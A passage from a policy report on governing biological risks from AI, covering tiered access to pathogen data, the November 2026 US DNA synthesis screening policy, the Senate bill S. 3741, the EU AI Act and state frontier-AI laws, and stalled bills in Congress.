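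The main reply is that the restrictions would be narrow, because nearly all biological data would stay at BDL-0 and most models would never need an assessment. Whether this holds depends on the implementing rules. BDL-1 could cover the genome of any virus that infects a plant or an animal, which would include a lot of ordinary biology. Regulators who wanted to keep the burden small could begin with the two highest levels.

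Pannu points out that scientists already accept limits on access to medical and genetic records, which shows that controlled access can work. But researchers can usually study a disease without knowing the patients' names, whereas vaccine designers need the dangerous part of viral data, which is the link between a mutation and its effect on the virus.

Delayed access to data could be especially harmful during an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Scientists would get the data when they needed it most, though nobody could make it secret again. This exception would not help research on the next pandemic before it starts, so routine requests would still need quick decisions.

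*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on promotion and tenure committees, warns that most such committees would give a scientist less credit for releasing a model under managed access than for releasing open software. It took years to persuade them to value even open software. The scientist would also have to pay to run the service. Funders could cover that cost, but universities would have to change what they reward.

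Data controls might let developers publish filtered models with less worry, because the data needed to restore a dangerous ability would be hard to obtain. This would suit scientists who value open models more than access to a few hazardous datasets. It would work only for abilities that depend on data not yet public.

### Data that is already public

The Pathogen Data Board would control only newly created data. Public databases already hold large collections of viral sequences, and people all over the world have copies. Epoch AI found 38 models trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences.

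Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the most dangerous abilities probably depend on measurements that scientists have not yet made in large quantities. A genome sequence does not show how easily a virus spreads. To predict that, a model may need experimental data linking many variants to their effects, which is expensive and takes expertise to produce. If so, governments still have time to control that data.

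This is the proposal's most important assumption, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it could be wrong. Some models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If larger models could predict other viral traits in the same way, restricting new measurements would achieve little and the tiers would need revision. Experiments like those of Maiwald and colleagues could help settle the question if they withheld measurements of viral traits as well as sequences.

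Until then, it seems sensible to restrict new data that links mutations to greater transmission or immune escape, but not sequences that anyone can already download. Restricting those sequences would inconvenience honest scientists and do almost nothing to prevent misuse.

### Developers in other countries

American rules would cover a large share of the field but not all of it. For their 2024 proposal, Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications that described biological models. Of these, 58% had an author in the United States, 19% in the United Kingdom and 14% each in China and Germany. Eighteen of the 20 models trained with the most computing power had an American author. In Epoch AI's later survey, the United States and China together account for most models.

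A foreign team could ignore American restrictions and publish its model openly. Strict rules might encourage this, and Hanke and colleagues warn that slow or inconsistent reviews could push development towards places with poor oversight. The argument is stronger for data, because one laboratory abroad could publish the measurements that an American laboratory had to withhold.

Supporters answer that countries share an interest in preventing pandemics and that almost all of them already condemn biological weapons. They want the United States to adopt rules first and other governments to follow with similar ones. The 2024 proposal would put effective tests ahead of complete uniformity. The data proposal's system, by its own account, can last only if every country with major biological laboratories joins. Neither proposal explains what would persuade a government that saw an advantage in staying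 out.

International collaboration gives American rules somewhat more reach. Of the 865 models for which Epoch AI had information on the developers, 29% involved organisations from more than one country. A foreign partner who wanted American data, money or computing power might have to accept American conditions. But a team that needed none of these could publish its model online, and the proposals would not stop someone in the United States from downloading it.

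## Proposals for checks at DNA synthesis and for a single biosecurity authority

After a developer has published a model's parameters, governments can still require checks on the DNA that people order to build its designs. Most laboratories buy their DNA from a supplier, which can check an order without knowing whether a model produced the design.

There are also far fewer suppliers than people who could run an open model, though many more than the handful of frontier developers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Suppliers also need a customer's name, payment and delivery address to fill an order.

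Concern about DNA orders predates current AI models, and *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Suppliers began screening voluntarily, and the US government first published guidance in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, but it largely relied on the suppliers' own statements that they did.

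### How a supplier handles an order

Suppose a university scientist orders a gene 1,500 letters long. The supplier first confirms who the customer is, using basic evidence such as an institutional email address and a matching delivery address. Software then compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds nothing of concern, the supplier makes and ships the DNA.

If the software finds a match, the supplier checks the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order, according to *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, which Gammack wrote while working at a company that makes synthetic DNA. Many matches are innocent, because vaccine researchers order pathogen genes and dangerous organisms share genes with harmless relatives. A reviewer might ask the biosafety officer at the customer's university whether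 the project exists.

The White House policy of November 2026 also requires DNA suppliers certified under it to report concerns they cannot resolve and to keep records for at least eight years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The records could help investigators trace an order that looked harmless when it arrived.

Human review is hard to avoid because malicious orders are so rare. Suppose one order in a million comes from someone who means harm, and the software flags that order along with 1% of the rest. Reviewers would then see about 10,000 innocent orders for each malicious one. They could rarely tell them apart from the sequence alone, so they would have to rely on what they knew about the customer. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) would face the same problem, since under the new policy the screening services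 also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. Unless NIST's reporting procedures filter out the obvious false alarms, agents could spend most of their time investigating legitimate orders, such as those for vaccine research.

### From matching sequences to judging function

Matching works only if a dangerous sequence resembles one in the database. Proteins with different sequences can do the same job, and AI design tools can find such alternatives. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that screening software missed some AI-redesigned protein sequences in computer-based tests, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies distributed fixes before the paper came out. Those fixes will need updating as the design tools improve.

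The alternative is to judge a sequence by what it does. Guidance from the US health department, HHS (2023), recommended expanding screening to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The 2024 framework set 13 October 2026 as the date for this change. Eleven days before that deadline, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had still not issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply the new standard. The November policy replaced the framework about three weeks after the deadline, and NIST must now maintain the list of "sequences of concern" and the algorithm for identifying them.

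Function is hard to judge from a short piece of DNA. The 2024 framework at first had suppliers examine stretches of 200 letters, while the new policy covers orders of 50 letters or more. Fifty letters can encode only 16 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and a typical protein has several hundred. A shorter limit makes the screening software harder to evade, but it also gives the software less sequence to analyze and increases the number of chance matches.

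One response is to examine an order as a whole. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* describes GED, an algorithm from Israel's Ben-Gurion University that estimates how hard it is to assemble the pieces in an order into a known toxin sequence. On the researchers' test data, it separated safe orders from disguised ones without a false alarm. This is promising, but real orders are more varied than a test set. GED also checks for known toxins, so it does not solve the problem of new designs.

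A screener that predicted function directly would itself be a biological AI model. Training it to recognize dangerous sequences might require data linking mutations to their effects, the kind that Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict. The screener could also help someone design a harmful sequence, so NIST would have to control who could use it.

### The policy of 5 November 2026

In May 2025 President Trump gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, arrived 15 months late. It takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

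The policy binds organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research, whether directly or through another grantee. They may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers and use a screening service that NIST has tested. NIST will write the standards and use red teams to test both the screening services and the suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science.

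Benchtop machines let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. Under the policy, a new machine must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This is a stronger control than vetting the buyer once, because people other than the buyer may later use the machine.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also relies on the False Claims Act, as the July research policy does. These penalties are serious for a university but don't affect a buyer with no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports an estimate that 25% of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Suppliers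 may choose to screen their private customers too, but NTI points out that nothing requires it, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

NIST may also struggle to carry out its duties under the policy, which are "subject to the availability of funding". The administration wants to cut NIST's laboratory programmes, and Endy doubts that the money will arrive in time. If NIST fell behind in testing screening services, suppliers could not become certified, and agencies would have to delay the rules or leave researchers with few places to buy DNA.

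### A law for every supplier

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill (S. 3741), would cover private buyers too. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026. It would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and to anyone who makes or resells the machines that synthesize it. It would include foreign suppliers with American customers, but not American suppliers that sell only abroad.

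The commerce secretary would have a year to write regulations requiring these suppliers to screen sequences and verify their customers. The department would audit suppliers and test them at random intervals with orders designed to expose lapses. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to correct the problem before it could lose its certification. To limit the burden, the regulations would let suppliers offer faster review to institutions with a good record and would exempt clearly harmless products.

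The bill also addresses people who split an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, each of which sees only a harmless-looking part. Suppliers could submit information about possible sequences of concern to a shared system that could detect split orders while protecting customers' privacy. The Commerce Department or an independent organisation would run it. No supplier could detect these orders alone, which is a good argument for having government arrange the system.

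| Feature | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Executive policy, which a later administration can change | Statute, with regulations from the Commerce Department |
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | Everyone selling synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
| Sequences covered | Orders of at least 50 letters | A list set by the commerce secretary, with no minimum length in the bill |
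| Benchtop machines | Must refuse unauthorised jobs, with limited offline use | Makers and resellers must screen; regulations would settle how |
| Records | At least eight years | No express requirement |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and liability for false claims | Court orders, and damages of up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for an organisation |
| Updates | Review at least every four years | Review at least every two years |

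The bill is weaker than the policy in some respects. It does not expressly require suppliers to keep records or report suspicious orders to the police, though the audits would be difficult without records. It is also unclear whether damages would apply separately to each unlawful order. If they would not, a large supplier might accept $750,000 as a business expense. Losing certification could hurt it more, because customers with federal funding would have to buy elsewhere.

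NTI has endorsed the bill. It also wants Congress to combine the bill with one in the House (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026) and extend coverage to American suppliers' foreign customers.

### The open letter of June 2026

GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that a letter calling for mandatory screening appeared late on 3 June 2026. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. This list comes from *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The signatories asked Congress to write a law that covers synthesis equipment as well as orders.

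The AI executives have an interest in a safeguard that another industry would operate and pay for, but that does not make their request insincere. In its own framework, published a week later, Anthropic asks for duties on frontier developers as well as wider protections against biological threats, so it was not offering screening as a substitute for regulating its models.

The manufacturers' support is more informative, since they would bear the cost. Gammack explains that screening delays orders and sometimes means turning down a sale, while a competitor that skips it may win the customer. A law would remove that disadvantage, but it could also protect large suppliers from smaller rivals that cannot afford a compliance department. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) take this risk seriously in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. They think publicly available NIST standards and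 a competitive market in screening services would help, because a small supplier could buy screening instead of building its own system.

None of these measures would give the government much control over AI developers. S. 3741 does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and neither the bill nor the policy would require a developer to test its models, restrict access to them or disclose what users had asked them. A developer that bought DNA for its own experiments would go through the same checks as any other customer.

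AI agents could also complicate the customer check. If an agent ordered DNA, the supplier would have to identify the person or company responsible for the agent. An automated laboratory that made DNA on its own machine and sold only experimental results might not count as a seller of DNA under the bill, although the machine's manufacturer would still have duties.

### A single biosecurity authority

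S. 3741 describes screening as a stopgap while the government works out a broader biosecurity strategy. Separate bodies now handle listed pathogens, risky research grants, exports of dangerous materials and DNA orders. The bill's sponsors think this division has slowed policymaking. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) agree in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the United States lacks clear, accountable oversight of biological risks.

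The bill would give the Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to list all federal biosecurity and biosafety powers, judge whether agencies use them well, and identify overlaps and gaps. The office would also write a plan for improving the system. Within another 90 days, it would tell Congress which powers should be in one place and whether that requires a new body. The first deadline looks optimistic, since the same office was given 90 days to replace the screening framework and took 18 months.

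The White House could start carrying out the plan by itself, within existing law, by aligning forms, inspections and definitions across agencies. Moving the Select Agent Program out of the two departments that run it would probably take an act of Congress.

Some proposals would create a dedicated authority from the outset. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, for example, would create an independent board able to block federal funding for dangerous life sciences research. The main argument for independence is that an agency that funds research has reasons to approve it. Because the board's power would be limited to grants, it would have no authority over a privately funded AI company.

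A broader authority might combine the Select Agent Program, the review of risky research and synthesis screening. A university working with an AI-designed virus could then deal with one regulator, with its own biologists and inspectors, from the grant application to the DNA order. But a merger would only combine agencies' existing powers. Almost all of those apply to pathogens, DNA or federally funded work, so the new authority still could not demand test results from an AI developer unless Congress separately gave it that power.

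If Congress did so, the authority would be well suited to overseeing biological AI models, whose risks are all biological. It would be less suited to overseeing general-purpose models, which also raise concerns about hacking and loss of control. The Commerce Department or another body would probably keep responsibility for those risks, so frontier developers would have two regulators. The biosecurity authority could run the biological tests and advise the other regulator on whether to stop a release.

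Reorganisation also has drawbacks. In 2003, after Congress merged all or part of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, the Government Accountability Office put the merger on its list of high-risk government programmes. A biosecurity merger would be much smaller, but it would reorganise the staff who run screening and inspections while NIST was trying to launch a new system. It would be safer to get screening working first.

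In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to study the field, proposed a more modest change, a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President, with a director appointed by the president. The office would coordinate federal agencies' work on biotechnology, both in regulation and in competition with other countries.

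Such an office could decide which agency should test biological AI models and press the agencies to use the same definitions. If it could only coordinate, it would have no power to inspect a developer, demand a model or block a release. The office would also both promote the industry and oversee its regulation, an arrangement that Congress abandoned for nuclear power in the 1970s. This conflict of interest would matter less if the office only coordinated, but it would be a reason not to give the office the final decision on whether a model was safe.

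### Whether screening could replace rules for models

Good screening of DNA orders is far from universal today. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of the more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without saying so, and the largest suppliers commonly screen, so the share of orders checked is probably much higher than one in ten. If every supplier screened well, there would be a reasonable case for leaving many AI models unregulated.

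Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases. They think screening requirements for the US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would adopt screening to keep American customers. But the overall reduction in risk might be much smaller than that share suggests, because someone planning an attack could look for a supplier without good checks.

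The European Commission has proposed mandatory screening for all suppliers in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. Britain's guidance is voluntary, and New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national rules, though some of its biggest suppliers belong to the international industry group and say they screen.

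Another gap concerns machines already in laboratories. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the November policy covers only new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require them to. The number of older machines in use will fall as they wear out, but nobody can be sure how quickly.

Orders split among suppliers also remain a problem. In one red-team exercise that Zakaria and colleagues cite, nearly all the suppliers tested filled orders that, taken together, should have raised an alarm. The shared system in S. 3741 is the most direct response, but it could not detect orders placed with suppliers outside it.

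Even perfect screening would miss some routes to harm. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. A person who already had a pathogen might ask a chatbot how to grow it without ever ordering DNA. Rules for general-purpose models could address that kind of help.

Screening DNA synthesis orders is easier to defend as a first priority than as a replacement for model safeguards. It places little burden on most honest scientists, and it also guards against misuse of old models, foreign models and models with published parameters, which rules on future releases cannot recall.

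Model safeguards can still add a lot. Suppose they stop half of the people seeking help with a dangerous design, and screening stops 80% of the orders from the rest. One attempt in ten would get through, compared with one in five if screening worked alone. Safeguards also affect how well screening works, since a model without them might help a customer deceive a supplier. If that reduced screening's success rate from 80% to 60%, two attempts in five would get through. Evaluators should therefore test before release whether a model helps people get past DNA screening, and share the results with screening services in time for them to respond.

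## What legislatures have enacted and where Congress has stalled

Few of the ideas for regulating AI developers have become law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute that requires the largest developers to deal with the risk of biological weapons. Congress has not, although members of both parties spent much of 2026 writing bills that would impose such a requirement.

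### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The European Commission can add a model trained with less computation if its abilities are comparable, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

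The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the model's parameters.

The EU's AI Act mentions biological weapons only in its preamble, as an example of a systemic risk. The detail is in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

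Signatories must examine every model in the group for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For biology, they must ask whether the model would make an attack or accident much easier to cause or much more damaging. The possible methods listed in the code include uplift studies with human participants and substitute tests for classified material. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. They then report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the market.

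The developer still decides how much biological capability is too much. It must define and justify risk tiers, but the code sets no numerical limit on acceptable uplift, so two companies could test equally capable models and reach different decisions.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers to challenge such decisions. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

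No American regulator has comparable powers over AI models, though the Commission appears not to have used them in a biological case yet.

### Whether the EU's rules cover biological AI models

Most biological AI models probably fall outside these rules. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally qualifies if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

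Evo 2 exceeds that computing figure about twentyfold, but it generates DNA. A regulator who wanted to cover it might argue that it is general because it performs many biological tasks, from predicting the effects of mutations to writing genomes. That argument would be difficult to make, because the guidelines exclude models built for a narrow purpose, such as modelling the weather, even when training took a lot of computing power. If Evo 2 did qualify, it would still be below the threshold for systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate it individually.

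The Act also exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university's genome model would usually qualify. The same model might not qualify if a company sold access to it, especially if customers used it for routine manufacturing. A language model trained further on genomes would be a different case, since it could remain a general-purpose model.

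The Act can therefore require a company to test its chatbot's knowledge of viruses, yet may require no test of a specialised model that designs viral proteins. Lowering the computing threshold would not change this, because the definition and the exemption would still exclude most specialised models.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act, and lists "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon as one source of it.

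New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million. New York and Illinois have largely followed California's definitions.

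| Law | In effect | Developers covered | Biological harm | Who receives reports or enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Those with models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Making biological attacks or accidents easier or more damaging | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
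| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Expert-level help with a biological weapon | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Largely as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
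| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Much as in California | Largely as in California | Emergency management agency; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state laws mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing. None lets an agency block a model's release on the grounds that the model could help someone grow a virus.

Incident-reporting rules would also give little warning. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York generally gives them 72 hours. But neither California's list of incidents nor the FRONTIER Act's covers a worrying test result, so California might learn of one only from a developer's later risk summary.

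Under these state laws, if a company promised to block detailed virology instructions and then released a model without the filter, the attorney general could sue without proving that anyone had been hurt. Neither the state laws nor the federal bills on frontier models cover biological AI models from universities.

### Britain

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI. Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto and won a large majority, but the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill to introduce them.

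A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Because the committee was concerned with human rights in general, its recommendations would reach well beyond biology. A single regulator would be convenient for companies that now deal with separate bodies for data, communications and competition, but it would still need biologists, either its own or the AI Security Institute's, to judge tests of a model's knowledge of viruses.

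### The Great American AI Act and its parts

The broadest recent attempt in Congress began on 4 June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covered much more than the safety of frontier models, including a long extension of a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats.

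The draft had jurisdiction problems because it also covered research funding, teacher training and workforce programmes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the drafters divided it into 11. The Science Committee approved its share in July, though the article is inconsistent about whether that share was all 11 bills or only some. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

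The main safety provisions went separately into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles communications and consumer protection. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democrats behind the June draft, pushed for a September markup, where the committee would amend the bill and vote on it (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By September Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a package that recombined the separate provisions. Neither the hearing nor the vote appears to have happened by early December.

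The Senate made less visible progress. Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, and Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz was also working on it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that they had not released the text by mid-September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that two weeks later the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

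The AI Kill Switch Act went to the House Homeland Security Committee, and a bill to protect AI whistleblowers had been in the Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on testing by the Energy Department also lacked enough support for a floor vote.

### Biosecurity and biological-data bills

Members introduced several narrower bills on biology, but most would promote research or protect data from theft.

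| Bill | What it would do | Duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | None as developers |
| Web of Biological Data Act | Have a national laboratory build a single point of access to biological datasets | None apparent |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (S. 4069, H.R. 7907) | Set standards for making data usable by AI models | None apparent |
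| Cloud LAB Act (S. 2676, H.R. 7801) | Create a national network of automated laboratories | None apparent |
| S. 3952 | Have NIST develop AI standards and evaluation tools, including to guard against biological threats | No clear duty to submit to tests |
| S. 4363 | Include engineering biology in the next biodefence threat assessment | None apparent |
| Two bills on critical infrastructure (S. 5502, S. 5522) | Have homeland security officials protect biotechnology and genetic data | None apparent |

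The Web of Biological Data Act is the most relevant to model training. NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), a press release from the biotechnology commission that Congress created, describes a system where American researchers could find well-organised data from many sources, with protections for cybersecurity and privacy. A pilot would follow within one year and the complete system within five.

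OpenAI endorsed this bill in September, along with the data standards bill and a third, the Scale Biology Act. The company said the bills would help prevent AI from accelerating biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. This claim overstates what the Web of Biological Data Act would do by itself. Keeping foreign hackers out of a database does not stop an approved user from training a dangerous model on its data, and better-organised data makes that training easier.

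The new system could still help if its managers applied something like the Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. A single point of access would make it easier to separate ordinary genomes from measurements of how mutations help a virus spread. Congress would only need to add a requirement to the bill that managers do this.

The bills on critical infrastructure are similarly limited. One would give homeland security officials 45 days to plan how to protect biotechnology under the existing system, and the other concerns the security of genetic data (National Law Review (2026)). Both treat the data mainly as something outsiders might steal or disrupt.

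### Federal override of state law

Congress can override state law, a power called preemption, and supporters of a national AI standard have tried to use it several times. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year Republicans left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes.

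Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that certain state laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the opposing argument of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state law. But pressure can work without a court ruling, as in Colorado, which replaced its AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were undecided.

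In Congress, the dispute has moved from whether to override state laws to which ones to override. The June draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, but would have kept laws on how people use them. The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, an arrangement called a federal floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted a week later that the full text had not been released.

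The wording of these proposals would affect whether a state could require developers to test whether frontier models help users grow viruses, and to publish the results before release. The June draft would probably have overridden both duties, since the testing takes place during development. The duty to publish looks like risk transparency, so the FRONTIER Act would override it, but the duty to test might survive. Under Trahan's outline, both could survive if federal law required less.

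Courts could struggle to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only when someone has been injured, while the federal law might allow 72 hours but also cover stolen model parameters. Congress could avoid years of litigation by having courts compare the laws one duty at a time and apply the stricter version of each.

The industry's main argument for a single standard is cost. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes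 that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. The argument is also weaker for catastrophic biological risks than for consumer products, because state frontier laws put most of their duties on a few very large companies.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as children's online safety for the states. Contagious diseases cross state lines, so there is a good case for a strong federal law on biology, but that does not justify removing state protections before such a law exists. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws.

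### November and December 2026

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, which people often oppose because of electricity prices, so the result is a poor measure of demand for biosecurity rules.

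The election results changed the bargaining over the FRONTIER Act. Trahan had needed Obernolte to get a bill through a Republican House, but the next House will be Democratic. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without him. Her revised version would widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

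Biology had a small place in the Democrats' plans. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for majority leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI. He asked for a plan to reduce national security risks "like cyber and biorisk" and support outside evaluators (Hickenlooper (2026)). In early December Democrats still had no clear consensus on what to include in a final bill, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

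Congress could still legislate on AI in other ways. Sponsors of other measures often try to attach them to the annual defence bill because it has passed every year for decades. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December the last of the relevant committee leaders agreed to add three bills restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

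At that point, negotiators had not released the text of the defence bill and neither chamber had voted on it. The chip bills would make it harder for Chinese companies to train large models. But they would not require anyone to test an American model for biological capabilities, and would do little about biological AI models that need few chips.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. The FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the DNA screening bill and the biological-data bills will lapse unless Congress passes them first, either separately or inside another bill. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text on the first day of the new Congress, but it gets a new number and the committees have to start over, even on the bills the Science Committee approved in July.

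The bills will lapse when this Congress ends, but the White House policies on risky research and DNA orders will not, nor will state laws. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days earlier.

### Committees, the calendar and expertise

Congress passes only a few per cent of the bills introduced, so the failure of any one needs little explanation. It is more surprising that no general law on frontier AI passed in a year when both parties and several leading developers were calling for action.

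Committee rivalry is part of the reason. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Cruz's view that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", and some incoming Democratic chairs agree. But dividing the draft into 11 bills should have resolved much of that rivalry. The FRONTIER Act went to one committee in July and still did not advance, which suggests that jurisdiction was not its main obstacle.

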